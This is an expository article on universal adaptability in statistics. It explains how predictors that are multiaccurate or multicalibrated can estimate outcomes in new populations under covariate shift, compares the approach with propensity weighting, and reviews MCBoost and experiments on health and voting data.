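# Universal adaptability: estimates from one population that stay valid in others

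## How can data from one population answer a question about another?

A statistical prediction function is universally adaptable if, once trained on data from one population, it can estimate averages in many other populations about as well as the standard methods that statisticians fit to each population separately. Kim, Kern and colleagues defined this property in *Universal adaptability* (2022) and proved that a condition from research on algorithmic fairness guarantees it.

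The motivating example is a study of a health trend across the United States. Researchers would ideally draw a random sample of patients from the whole country, but that means coordinating with hospitals everywhere. Collecting data at a single hospital is cheaper and easier, but its patients may be older or sicker than patients elsewhere. A national average also may not be what people want. Each hospital would rather have a figure for its own region and patients, so many hospitals could use the same study, each for a different population.

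The patients in the study belong to the source population, from which researchers collected both covariates and outcomes. Covariates are a person's recorded characteristics, such as age, sex and smoking status. The outcome is whatever the study measured, such as whether the patient died within fifteen years. Another hospital's patients form a target population, for which only the covariates are available. The goal is to estimate the target's average outcome, μₜ = Eₜ[Y], where Y is the outcome. The subscripts s and t mark averages over the source and the target, and X stands for the covariates. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 and 0, the average is the share of people who have it.

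An analyst can use the target's covariates to predict its outcomes only if something carries over from the source. Kim and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that the two populations differ in their mix of covariates, but the outcome depends on the covariates in the same way in both. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability. Under it, if you already know a person's covariates, knowing which population they come from doesn't help you predict Y. The assumption fails if, for example, the second hospital has better surgeons and no covariate records the quality of surgery. Two patients with identical records then face different risks, and the analyst has no target outcomes with which to detect the difference.

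In *Universal Adaptability*, the slides of a talk on the same work, Kim and Kern add a second assumption, positivity, which means that every kind of person in the target must have some chance of appearing in the source. If a study has no patients over eighty, no statistical method can create direct information about them.

### Propensity weighting

Suppose a source population is half young and half old, and 10% of the young and 50% of the old have the outcome. The source average is 30%. The target population is 80% young and 20% old. Under covariate shift, the rate within each age group stays the same, so the true target average is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. Using the source average for the target would overstate the rate by two thirds.

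Reweighting the source corrects this. Each person's importance weight is their group's share of the target divided by its share of the source, which is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for young people and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for old people. In a source sample of 1,000 people, 50 of the 500 young and 250 of the 500 old have the outcome. Counting each young case 1.6 times and each old case 0.4 times gives 80 + 100 = 180 cases per 1,000, which is the correct 18%.

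The same arithmetic works for any set of covariates. Write w(x) for the importance weight of covariate value x, that is, its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. Then

μₜ = Eₛ[w(X) · Y].

In the plain source average, each x counts in proportion to its source frequency. Multiplying by w(x) replaces that frequency with the target frequency. Under covariate shift, the outcome rate at x is the same in both populations, so the weighted source average estimates the target average.

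With two age groups anyone can read the weights off a table. With ten covariates, most combinations turn up once or never in the data, and the analyst needs a model. The usual one is a model of the propensity score, which Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced in 1983:

e(x) = Pr[source | X = x].

When we pool equal numbers of people from the source and the target, we can write e(x) for the probability that a person with covariates x came from the source. In the example, e(x) is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.8), about 38%, for a young person and 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), about 71%, for an old person. By Bayes' rule, the odds of coming from the target, (1 − e(x)) / e(x), equal the importance weight, which is 1.6 for the young person and 0.4 for the old one. Pooling in other proportions multiplies every weight by the same constant. Computing the weights this way is useful in practice because telling source members from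 target members is an ordinary classification problem, and statisticians have plenty of tools for those.

In medicine, the propensity score is usually the probability that a person receives a treatment. Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* that, up to scaling, this is the same kind of quantity as the propensity score used here, because it compares the people selected for treatment with the whole population they came from.

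Propensity weighting, or IPSW (inverse propensity score weighting), then takes two steps. The analyst first chooses a class of candidate functions and finds the member σ that best separates source covariates from target covariates. Logistic regression is the most common choice. The second step averages the source outcomes with the fitted weights:

estimate = Eₛ[ (1 − σ(X)) / σ(X) · Y ].

The estimate is unbiased if the chosen class contains the true propensity score. Otherwise the weights are wrong and the estimate may be biased. Researchers have long used the method despite this risk. Kim and colleagues cite applications to job training and later earnings, to hormone therapy and heart disease, and to HIV treatment, where the reweighted estimates differed enough between populations to change treatment policy. Statisticians have also developed variants that use the propensity score to match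 similar people across the two populations, or that combine weighting with a model of the outcome.

All of this work must be repeated for each target hospital. A second hospital has different patients and so needs different weights, which requires a new regression comparing a sample of its covariates with the source's. Someone must then average the original study's individual outcome records again using the new weights. Kim and Kern stress that this work falls to the target communities, some of which have neither the data nor the staff for it. Populations also change, so a propensity score fitted to last year's patients may not suit this year's.

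### Imputation

The alternative is to model the outcome and leave the shift alone. Using source data only, the analyst trains a predictor p, a function that takes a person's covariates and returns an estimate of the outcome between 0 and 1. The estimate for a target is the predictor's average output over the target's covariates:

estimate = Eₜ[p(X)].

Statisticians call this imputation, because the prediction is used in place of the missing outcome. The hospital that ran the study could publish p once, and any other hospital could apply it to its own patients.

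| | Propensity weighting | Imputation |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst fits | A propensity score, one for each target | A predictor of the outcome, one for all targets |
| Data for fitting | Covariates from source and target | Covariates and outcomes from the source |
| Data for the estimate | Covariates and outcomes from the source, reweighted | Covariates from the target |

A perfect predictor, one that returns the true average outcome E[Y | X = x] for every x, would give the right answer in every target that satisfies the assumptions, but we can't expect to learn one from a limited sample with many covariates. A predictor that does well on the source may still be wrong elsewhere. Its predictions may be too high for some people and too low for others, with errors that cancel over the source but not over a population with a different mix of people. Imputation therefore needs a predictor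 whose errors cancel under many different mixes. Computer scientists had already described such predictors for another purpose.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

The purpose was fairness. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, consider a lender that predicts who will repay a mortgage. People in one community are, on average, poor and unlikely to repay. A learning algorithm built to maximise the lender's returns might give everyone there the same low probability and distinguish more finely between applicants elsewhere, where there is more money to make. The predictions for the community would be right on average, but its creditworthy members would be refused.

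Checking averages for a few broad groups, such as those defined by race or sex, does not catch this. Checking every conceivable group would, but passing that check would essentially require perfect predictions, which cannot be learned from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use a large collection of groups that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree. The groups may overlap and need not involve any legally protected characteristic. The set of groups on which a predictor's average error is checked is called an audit class.

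A predictor passes the weaker form of the check, and is called multiaccurate, if its average prediction in every group of the audit class is within a small tolerance α of the true average. It passes the stronger form, and is called multicalibrated, if this also holds among the people in each group who receive the same prediction. For example, if a multicalibrated predictor assigns 20% to some of the people in a group, about 20% of them have the outcome. The formal definition lets the predictor fail on a small fraction of each group, because some predicted values may be too rare to check. Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, with a tolerance at most twice as large.

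Two simple examples from the same paper show that requiring calibration and enlarging the audit class are separate ways to make the requirements on a predictor stricter. In the first, everyone in a group has a true probability of one half, and the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. Its average over the group is correct, so it passes the multiaccuracy check there, but it is badly calibrated because only half of the people assigned 1 have the outcome. In the second, half of the group is certain to have the outcome, the other half is certain not to, and the predictor assigns one half to everybody. This predictor is calibrated on the group as a whole, but if the half certain to have the outcome is added to the audit class as its own group, even the weaker multiaccuracy check reveals an error of 50 percentage points.

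Hébert-Johnson and colleagues called the weaker condition "multi-accurate in expectation". *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) introduced the shorter name. Multiaccuracy takes less data and computation to achieve than multicalibration, but it does not provide many of the properties that make multicalibration attractive (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Low-Degree Multicalibration*). Those properties have uses far outside lending. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), lists uses in pseudorandomness, computational complexity and applying estimates from one population to another.

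The Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness sponsors some of this research. It is a group of theoretical computer scientists directed by Omer Reingold of Stanford University, who also organises its annual meetings. According to the Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021), its thirteen principal investigators share $2 million a year for four years from January 2021, with a possible extension to seven years. Kim and colleagues credit the collaboration with part of the funding for three of their five authors (Kim, Shafi Goldwasser and Reingold). The 2021 preprint on importance weights by Gopalan and colleagues is more loosely connected to the collaboration, through Reingold, whose funding note in the preprint names a National Science Foundation award and not the collaboration.

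To bring the fairness condition to bear on other populations, Kim and colleagues replaced groups with weightings. A weighting c attaches a number c(x) to each covariate value, and a group is the special case in which members get 1 and everyone else gets 0. The predictor p is multiaccurate on the source if, for every weighting c in the audit class,

| Eₛ[ c(X) · (Y − p(X)) ] | ≤ α.

The average here covers the whole source population, so the same α allows a larger average error in a small group than in a large one. With α = 0.01, the average error inside a group that makes up 5% of the source can be as large as 20 percentage points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error relative to the size of the group, which rules out an error this large at the same α.

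Kim and colleagues call the condition in this formula multicalibration, though they note that others often call it multiaccuracy. From here on, multiaccuracy means this weaker condition, and multicalibration means the stronger one, which must also hold among people with the same prediction. Unlike a group, a weighting can take any value, so it can describe the target population of the example by giving each young person 1.6 and each old person 0.4.

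## Why does a fairness condition give valid estimates in new populations?

Averages over the source, weighted by the importance weights, match averages over the target. A predictor whose average error is near zero under those weights therefore has an average error near zero in the target too. Fairness to a group is the special case where the target population is the group itself. If the group makes up a tenth of the source, its members have an importance weight of 10 and everyone else has a weight of 0. A predictor that is right on average within the group is also right on average for a hospital that treats only patients from that group. Multiaccuracy extends this from groups to every weighting in the audit class, so an analyst who wants one predictor for many hospitals needs an audit class that contains, at least roughly, the weights for each hospital.

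### The definition and the theorem

Kim and colleagues judge a predictor against what propensity weighting would have achieved. They fix a source and a class Σ of candidate propensity scores, such as all those that logistic regression can produce. Each candidate σ implies a weight

w_σ(x) = (1 − σ(x)) / σ(x).

A predictor p is (Σ, β)-universally adaptable if, for every target population t,

| Eₜ[p(X)] − μₜ | ≤ | Eₛ[ w_σ(X) · Y ] − μₜ | + β,

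where σ is the member of Σ that best fits the shift from the source to t. The left side is the error of imputation, and the right side is the error of propensity weighting plus an allowance β. The analyst refits σ for each target but never changes p.

A perfect predictor would meet this definition with β = 0 for every class Σ, as Kim and colleagues point out in their slides. It would be valid under every shift, which is more than anyone needs. The definition requires validity only under the shifts in Σ, which an analyst could have modelled anyway.

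The theorem takes all the weights w_σ, for σ in Σ, as the audit class. Suppose p is multiaccurate on the source for this class, with tolerance α. Then, for every target and every σ in Σ, the inequality above holds with β = α + Δ(σ), where

Δ(σ) = Eₛ | w_σ(X) − w(X) |.

Δ is the misspecification error, the average gap over the source between the model's weights and the true importance weights w. It is zero if σ is the true propensity score. (The main text of the 2022 paper prints the odds the other way up, as σ / (1 − σ). The proof needs the gap between the weights themselves, and Ye and Li (2024), in *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, define it that way.)

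The same predictor has a better guarantee for some targets than for others because Δ depends on the target. The allowance is close to α if Σ describes a hospital's shift well, but it may be too large to be useful otherwise. Computing Δ exactly would require the true weights, which are unknown, a problem that propensity weighting shares. A larger Σ makes a small Δ more likely, but it also enlarges the audit class and makes multiaccuracy harder to achieve.

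### The proof

The proof begins by rewriting the error in the target as an average over the source:

μₜ − Eₜ[p(X)] = Eₜ[Y − p(X)] = Eₛ[ w(X) · (Y − p(X)) ].

This is the reweighting identity from the previous section, with the prediction error Y − p(X) in place of Y. It still holds because p depends only on the covariates, so under covariate shift the average prediction error at each x is the same in both populations.

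The true weights w are unknown, so the next step swaps in the model's weights and keeps account of the difference:

Eₛ[ w · (Y − p) ] = Eₛ[ w_σ · (Y − p) ] + Eₛ[ (w − w_σ) · (Y − p) ].

Because w_σ belongs to the audit class, the multiaccuracy condition keeps the term with w_σ between −α and α. In the term with w − w_σ, Y and p are both between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the term is at most the average absolute value of w − w_σ, which is Δ(σ). The imputation error is therefore at most α + Δ(σ). The propensity weighting error is never negative, so adding it to the right-hand side gives the inequality in the definition.

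The argument holds regardless of how the analyst trained p. But the theorem is about whole populations, so its bound doesn't include the random error from a finite sample.

### The example of the young and the old

Recall the source that is half young and half old, with outcome rates of 10% and 50%, and the target that is 80% young, with a true average of 18%. A predictor that returns 30% for everyone is right on average over the source. Under the target's weights, 1.6 for the young and 0.4 for the old, its average error is

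0.5 × 1.6 × (10% − 30%) + 0.5 × 0.4 × (50% − 30%) = −16 + 4 = −12 points.

Averaging this predictor over the target gives 30%, 12 points above the true 18%. An analyst could have found this error using source data alone by checking the predictor under these weights. A predictor that returns 10% for the young and 50% for the old has no error under these weights or any others that depend only on age.

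Now suppose that smoking matters too. Half of the young people in the source smoke, and 15% of these smokers have the outcome, compared with 5% of the young non-smokers. The rate among all young people in the source is still 10%. In the target, 75% of the young smoke.

| | Share of source | Share of target | True weight | Age-only weight | Rate of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young smokers | 25% | 60% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 15% |
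| Young non-smokers | 25% | 20% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 5% |
| Old | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% |

The true target average is now 0.6 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 20%. An analyst whose propensity model includes only age gets 18%, as does imputation with the predictor that returns 10% and 50%. The age-only weights are off by 0.8 for both halves of the young, who make up half of the source, so Δ is 0.4. The theorem therefore allows an error of up to 40 points, twenty times the actual error of 2 points.

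The bound is so loose because the proof assumes that Y and p could differ by as much as 1 wherever the weights are wrong. On average they differ by much less. If m(x) is the true outcome rate at x, we can replace Y with m(X) in the term that produces Δ, which becomes

Eₛ[ (w − w_σ) · (m − p) ].

Here m and p differ by 5 points for each half of the young, and 0.4 × 5 points equals the actual error of 2 points. Because of the product, this term is zero if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Statisticians call an estimate with this property doubly robust. Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, prove a version for treatment effects, where the analyst subtracts the average outcome without a treatment from the average outcome with it. Two multiaccurate predictors, one for each case, give the average effect to within 2α if the initial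 outcome models were right or if the audit class contains the inverse propensity scores.

### What "competes with propensity weighting" means

The error of propensity weighting is Eₛ[ (w_σ − w) · Y ], which is at most Δ(σ) by the same reasoning. The worst-case error is therefore Δ(σ) for propensity weighting and α + Δ(σ) for imputation. "Competes" refers to these worst-case errors, and either method can be more accurate for a given target.

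In the smoking example, a multiaccurate predictor can do better or worse than age-only weighting. A predictor that returns 15%, 5% and 50% for the three groups gives the correct 20%, while age-only weighting gives 18%. Another predictor might swap the values for young smokers and young non-smokers, returning 5%, 15% and 50%. It still passes every multiaccuracy check based on age, because its average for the young is still 10%. In the target, however, it gives 0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 16%, an error of 4 points, twice that of age-only weighting. In the mortality data that Kim and colleagues used, each method also did better for some demographic groups.

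### Where the guarantee fails

These results assume covariate shift, meaning that the outcome depends on the recorded covariates in the same way in both populations. If nobody had recorded smoking in the example, this assumption would fail, because the outcome rate among young people is 10% in the source and 12.5% in the target. The age-only weights would then be the true weights for the recorded covariates, so Δ would be zero and the theorem would seem to guarantee an error of at most α, but the actual error would still be 2 points. Propensity weighting would have the same error.

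Kern and colleagues argue that multiaccuracy can help even when an unrecorded variable affects both treatment and outcome. In their setting, the treated patients are the source and all patients are the target. They state that the estimated effect is right to within 2α if the audit class contains the inverse propensity scores averaged over the unrecorded variable, and they warn that nobody can verify this condition from observational data. The smoking example suggests that the condition is too weak even when it holds. The predictor that returns 10% and 50% passes the check for every function of age, including any such average, but is still 2 points off. It is safer to correct the predictor on a small randomised trial, where chance alone decides who gets the treatment, as they also propose.

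The guarantee also fails without positivity, the assumption that every kind of person in the target could have appeared in the source. If a tenth of the target is over eighty and the source has nobody that old, errors on these patients could shift the estimate by up to 10 points. Δ would not include these errors because it is an average over the source. Kern and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring finite importance weights.

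For groups that are rare but present in the source, the guarantee holds but may be weak. If a group makes up 5% of the source, α = 0.01 allows an error of up to 20 percentage points in that group, and the same bound applies to a hospital whose patients all come from it. Ye and Li (2026) give the general rule in *Multicalibration Boosting*. If the audit class contains a function h proportional to the importance weight, the bound on the target error is α divided by the average of h over the source. When h indicates membership in a group, that average is the group's share of the source. Adding the true weight of 20 to the audit class lowers the bound to 0.01, but the predictor must then be twenty times as accurate on the group, and the study may have too few members of the group to achieve that.

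### Beyond a single average

If a hospital wants to use the predictions for individual patients as well as their average, the predictions should also be calibrated in its own population. Multiaccuracy doesn't ensure this, but full multicalibration can. Kim and colleagues note that the stronger condition gives a stronger form of universal adaptability, and Theorem 9 of Ye and Li gives conditions under which calibration carries over. The audit class must contain the product of each possible importance weight and each function the hospital wants to check, such as membership of a group or of the set of people with a given prediction. The predictor then passes the hospital's checks in the target population to within α plus a term proportional to the gap between the true weights and the closest ones in the class.

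Full multicalibration can also improve the estimated average. It rules out the predictor that reverses smokers and non-smokers, because 15% of the young people given a prediction of 5% have the outcome. In that example, a predictor that is exactly multicalibrated for the two age groups must either give all young people 10% or give smokers 15% and non-smokers 5%. Its estimate for the target is 18% or 20%, so it is never worse than age-only weighting.

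The same theorem covers a source pooled from several hospitals. Each hospital has its own importance weights relative to the target, and the bound sums the resulting gaps, weighted by each hospital's share of the data. If covariate shift holds across all of them, the analyst can also treat the pool as one source. A group missing from one hospital then only needs to appear in another.

Many medical studies of survival time end while some patients are still alive. Ye and Li extended universal adaptability to these censored data in their 2024 paper. For each patient, they estimate survival from all N patients and again without that patient. They then replace the patient's outcome with N times the first estimate minus N − 1 times the second. These values are individually noisy, and some fall below 0 or above 1, but their average closely follows the survival curve. The method needs a stronger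 assumption than the one for uncensored data. Both survival and the time at which observation stops must depend on the covariates in the same way in the two populations.

*HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) allows the check to use many other functions of outcome and prediction in place of the prediction error Y − p(X), and one choice gives prediction intervals. Suppose we want a lower limit l(x) that 90% of outcomes exceed. The check then measures how far the share of outcomes above the limit is from 90% under every weighting in the audit class. In a new target population, the share above the limit is within α + β of 90%, where β is the root-mean-square gap between the true importance weights and the closest ones in the class. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.02, the share is between 87% and 93%. Two such limits make a two-sided interval. According to Deng and colleagues, the earlier method of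 Tibshirani and co-authors required knowing the weights exactly.

An interval can have correct coverage and still be uninformative. For example, a lower limit set at random to minus infinity 90% of the time and to plus infinity otherwise has 90% coverage but contains no information. A stricter condition, which also checks coverage among people with the same limit, rules this out, much as multicalibration rules out some predictors that are only multiaccurate. Deng and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions on the outcome's distribution, their procedure's limits stay close to the ideal ones if they start close.

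They also prove a result about the accuracy of individual predictions in the target, measured by squared error. It requires a second class of functions that contains a good approximation of the true outcome rate m(x), which is a strong requirement because the approach is motivated by the difficulty of learning m. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It shows that if the audit class is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor has nearly the lowest possible squared error in every target under covariate shift. However, the theorem requires a tiny calibration error, about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ when squared, for a predictor with ten distinct values to come within 0.3 of the lowest possible error.

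### When the outcomes themselves change

Wu and colleagues mainly study the case that covariate shift excludes, where the outcome depends on the covariates differently in different populations. They let the weightings in the audit class depend on the outcome as well as the covariates. Suppose the class contains the ratio of target to source frequencies for every combination of covariates and outcome. Then recoding a multicalibrated predictor's predictions, such as replacing every 20% with 30%, cannot lower its mean squared error in any target by more than 2√α. They show that this property is essentially equivalent to invariance, a goal from earlier research on prediction in changing environments. The goal is to find a summary of the covariates that relates to the outcome in the same way in every environment.

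In one of their examples, a covariate X₁ influences the outcome Y, and Y influences a second covariate X₂, each with some random noise. When the two noises are equally large, the best predictor in the source population is the average of X₁ and X₂. If X₂ is noisier in another population, the average is no longer the best predictor there. Adding the weighting Y − X₂ to the audit class rules out the average, while the predictor that uses X₁ alone passes. That predictor is less accurate in the source but stays valid when the noise in X₂ changes.

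A perfect predictor always passes with ordinary weightings, but when the weightings involve the outcome, there may be no predictor that passes. In the example with unrecorded smoking, no predictor based on age does. If it gives young and old people different values, the value for the young would have to be both 10% for the source and 12.5% for the target. If it gives everyone the same value, that value would have to be both 30% for the source and 20% for the target. An analyst who has only covariates from the target also can't tell how often each outcome occurs with them. To choose the weightings, the analyst needs outcome data from several populations or an assumption about how the outcomes might change.

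## How is such a predictor built, and how does it compare with propensity weighting?

Kim and colleagues build their predictor with MCBoost, a procedure that repeatedly finds and corrects errors in an existing predictor. The starting point can be anything, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees) or a single constant. The analyst also needs source data held back from the predictor's training, split into a calibration set for finding errors and a validation set for confirming them. Each round has four steps:

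1. On the calibration set, subtract each person's prediction from their outcome. The differences are called residuals.
2. Fit a simple regression model, the auditor, that predicts the residuals from the covariates. Call the fitted function c.
3. On the validation set, compute the average of c(X) · (Y − p(X)). This is the multiaccuracy check with c as the weighting.
4. If the average exceeds the tolerance α, add a multiple of c to p and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

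The validation set matters because a regression fits some pattern in almost any data, and patterns that arose by chance mostly don't recur in data from new people. To get full multicalibration, the analyst also sorts people into bins by their current prediction, fits an auditor in each bin and corrects the predictions in the worst bin.

Suppose the predictor starts by returning 30% for everyone in the source that is half young and half old, where the outcome rates are 10% and 50%. The residuals then average −20 points for the young and +20 for the old, which any auditor that includes age will detect. If each correction adds half of c, the predictions move to 20% and 40%, then to 15% and 45%, and keep approaching the true rates.

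The stopping rule can end the procedure too early. With α = 0.01, the procedure stops after one correction, because the average in step 3 has fallen from 0.04 to 0.01. The predictions are then 20% and 40%, which give an estimate of 24% in the target that is 80% young, 6 points too high. The average fell mainly because c became smaller. In their 2026 paper, Ye and Li divide the average by the root-mean-square size of c. By that measure, the violation is still 0.10 after the first correction, so the procedure continues. It makes five corrections in all and ends at 10.6% and 49.4%. The estimate for the target is then 18.4%, close to the true 18%.

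Analysts may also limit the number of rounds. Kern and colleagues set α to one millionth and allowed at most five rounds. If the procedure stops because it reaches this limit, the resulting predictor may not have passed the check that the universal adaptability theorem requires.

### Convergence and the functions covered

Each correction lowers the squared error if its size is right. Adding ηc to the predictor changes the average squared error by

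−2η · Eₛ[c · (Y − p)] + η² · Eₛ[c²].

The best choice of η is Eₛ[c · (Y − p)] / Eₛ[c²], which lowers the squared error by the square of Ye and Li's normalised violation. Every correction therefore removes more than α² from the squared error, which starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 1/α² corrections, or 10,000 for α = 0.01. Ye and Li prove a bound of this form and a much better one for squared error, in which the number of corrections grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Their proof assumes that the auditor always finds a correction that is at least a fixed fraction as good as the best available. The number of people needed in the data grows roughly as 1/α², so halving α requires about four times as many.

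The final predictor is accurate under every weighting function that a sum of auditor fits can approximate, with a tolerance proportional to the function's size. Summing fits adds nothing for a linear auditor, because a sum of linear functions is linear, but it adds a lot for trees. A tree with one split on one covariate takes only two values, while a sum of k such trees can take k + 1 values, and sums of deeper trees can approximate complicated functions of several covariates. With unlimited data and rounds, the predictor converges to the one with the lowest squared error among those that can be reached by adding such functions to the starting predictor.

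With limited data, later corrections increasingly fit noise. Ye and Li simulated this with five continuous covariates and two binary ones representing gender and ethnicity. The best stopping point depended on the combined size of all the steps, but hardly on the size of each one, and it came later in larger samples. Cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data to test a predictor built on the rest, chose the stopping point well. Stopping when performance on a separate monitoring sample no longer improved did slightly worse, because that sample could not be used for the corrections.

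In the same simulations, splitting the calibration data by group and by predicted value improved calibration but slightly raised the squared error, because each cell held fewer people. At its best stopping point, MCBoost was at least as accurate as the linear model it started from, but somewhat less accurate than ordinary boosting, which is designed only to minimize squared error. Random forests often had a lower squared error than linear models but larger average errors within groups, so a low squared error alone doesn't ensure accuracy within groups.

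### The mortality experiment

Kim and colleagues tested the method on two American health surveys. The source was the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES III), with 20,050 adults, and the target was the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), with 19,738. Death records exist for both, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the target's actual mortality. The outcome was death within fifteen years, and the ten covariates included age, sex, ethnicity, income, smoking, health and body mass index.

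Mortality was 27.67% in the source and 17.57% in the target. People aged 75 and over made up 14% of the source and 7% of the target. But age doesn't explain the whole gap, because mortality was higher in the source within every age band.

The researchers built the predictor by training a random forest and correcting it with MCBoost, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small) as the auditor. They compared the corrected forest with the uncorrected one, two forms of propensity weighting, and a hybrid that trains a forest on source data reweighted towards the target. The table gives the errors in percentage points. Its last two columns summarise the absolute errors for twelve overlapping subgroups defined by sex, age or ethnicity.

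| Method | Error for the whole target | Mean error over subgroups | Largest subgroup error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source average | 10.10 | 6.50 | 18.55 |
| Propensity weighting, one model | 2.37 | 2.02 | 4.23 |
| Propensity weighting, one model per subgroup | – | 1.66 | 5.23 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 2.14 | 6.03 |
| Random forest after MCBoost | 0.52 | 1.11 | 2.19 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 | 2.10 | 5.40 |

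The hybrid was the most accurate for the target as a whole, but it needs a new propensity model and a new forest for every target. The corrected forest used only source data and had the smallest errors across the subgroups. It was more accurate than the uncorrected forest in all twelve subgroups except people aged 75 and over.

The result was closer against subgroup-specific weighting, which the corrected forest beat in seven subgroups and lost to in five. The forest was clearly worse for people aged 18 to 24, with an error of 1.76 percentage points against 0.39 for weighting. Only 2.23% of that group died, so the forest was off by 79% of the true rate. The same error would matter little for people over 75, most of whom died, but it makes the estimate for young adults close to useless.

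The paper's results table has no standard errors, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The average mortality in a simple random sample the size of the target has a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is larger than the gap between the corrected forest and the hybrid. The improvement over the source average is far too large to be chance, and the consistent gains over the uncorrected forest are also good evidence of a real improvement, although the subgroups overlap. The experiment is weaker evidence that the method beats careful weighting.

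### The voting experiment and the choice of auditor

Kim and colleagues tested much larger shifts in a second experiment. The source was 31,319 online interviews with volunteers by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. A reference set of 20,000 people came from higher-quality surveys. The outcome was whether someone had voted in the 2014 midterm election, and the covariates were age, sex, education, ethnicity and region.

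The researchers fitted a propensity score between the two datasets and raised its odds to a power q to create artificial targets. Someone with an importance weight of 2 at q = 1 has a weight of 4 at q = 2 and 8 at q = 3, before any rescaling. They repeated this with three models of the shift: logistic, logistic with interactions between pairs of covariates, and a decision tree.

Propensity weighting was nearly unbiased even under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely, especially under the logistic shifts. Large weights commonly cause this problem because they let a few people dominate the average. Trimming the weights made the estimates more stable but biased them when the shift was extreme. The error of the uncorrected forest grew steadily with q. MCBoost with a ridge auditor kept the error low and competitive with weighting, with reasonable variance. With a tree auditor, it did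 well when the shift was tree-shaped but had considerable errors under both logistic shifts.

A linear auditor suits small logistic shifts because the weights are then nearly linear in the covariates. A logistic propensity model gives weights of the form e^(−z), where z is a linear function of the covariates, and e^(−z) is close to 1 − z when z is small. Ye and Li cite this argument from the supplement to the original paper. At z = 0.2, e^(−z) is 0.82 and 1 − z is 0.80, but the approximation fails for strong shifts, since at z = 2 the values are 0.14 and −1. The ridge auditor may still have worked under strong shifts because, as the double robustness argument showed, errors in the weights matter only where the predictions are also wrong.

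In Ye and Li's 2026 simulations, the targets were subgroups and reweighted populations defined by nonlinear functions of two covariates. Trees lowered both the average error and the squared error much more than constant and linear auditors, which improved the estimates only slightly. The two sets of results are compatible because a logistic shift changes the weights smoothly with many covariates at once, which a shallow tree approximates poorly, whereas a linear function can't represent a weight that rises and then falls.

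Ye and Li recommend matching the auditor to the expected shifts where possible and using trees when little is known about them. The voting experiment is a reason for caution about defaulting to trees. Their general version of MCBoost can compare several candidate corrections in each round and apply the one with the largest violation, so an analyst could include both a linear model and a tree. Testing the final predictor on held-out source data under a range of plausible weights would also be sensible.

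The auditor's covariates matter as much as its form. When Ye and Li left gender and ethnicity out of both the auditor and the grouping of the data, even tree auditors barely reduced the errors within gender and ethnic groups. Increasing the number of prediction bins made little difference.

### Treatment effects

To estimate a treatment's effect on each person, Kern and colleagues trained one random forest on treated people and another on untreated people, corrected both with MCBoost, and took the difference between their predictions. They compared these estimates with those from a causal forest, a type of random forest designed to estimate treatment effects.

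The simulated people had ten covariates, two of which determined the size of the effect. The table shows mean squared errors in the estimated individual effects, averaged over 25 runs. As in the voting experiment, a larger exponent means a stronger shift. For comparison, guessing the average effect for everyone would give an error of roughly 34 without a shift.

| Training sample | Shift exponent | Causal forest | Two forests | Two forests after MCBoost |
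|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 23.7 |
| 500 | 1 | 39.1 | 34.8 | 22.5 |
| 500 | 2 | 54.0 | 40.2 | 22.7 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 7.9 | 14.9 | 11.3 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 10.4 | 18.6 | 14.4 |

Kern and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and efficiency. The causal forest uses the data more efficiently when the population stays the same or the sample is large, but the corrected forests are more robust when the sample is small and the population changes.

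The comparison somewhat favors MCBoost, because its corrections used data from 500 additional people that the other two methods did not have. This doubles the data when the training sample is 500 but adds only a tenth when it is 5,000. With 5,000 training people and an exponent of 1, the correction still lowered the error from 14.9 to 11.3, so the extra data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But with 2,000 training people and the same exponent, the correction raised the average error from 19 to 541, which suggests that at least one of the 25 runs failed.

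Weighting had mixed results in the same study. Reweighting the causal forest towards the target raised its error from 10.4 to 41 with 5,000 people and an exponent of 2. In a second simulation, where the effect depended on all ten covariates, reweighting lowered the error from 53 to 35 at an exponent of 1, while MCBoost lowered the error of the two forests only from 94 to 84. An analyst who knows the target and has its covariates may therefore do better with weighting, but this isn't guaranteed.

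Kern and colleagues also used data from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in an observational study of 52,335 women and a randomised trial of 14,531. Women on the therapy had systolic blood pressure 3.2 mmHg lower than the other women in the observational study, but 0.5 mmHg higher in the trial. The observational comparison was misleading because the women who had chosen the therapy were nearly three years younger on average and had a lower body mass index.

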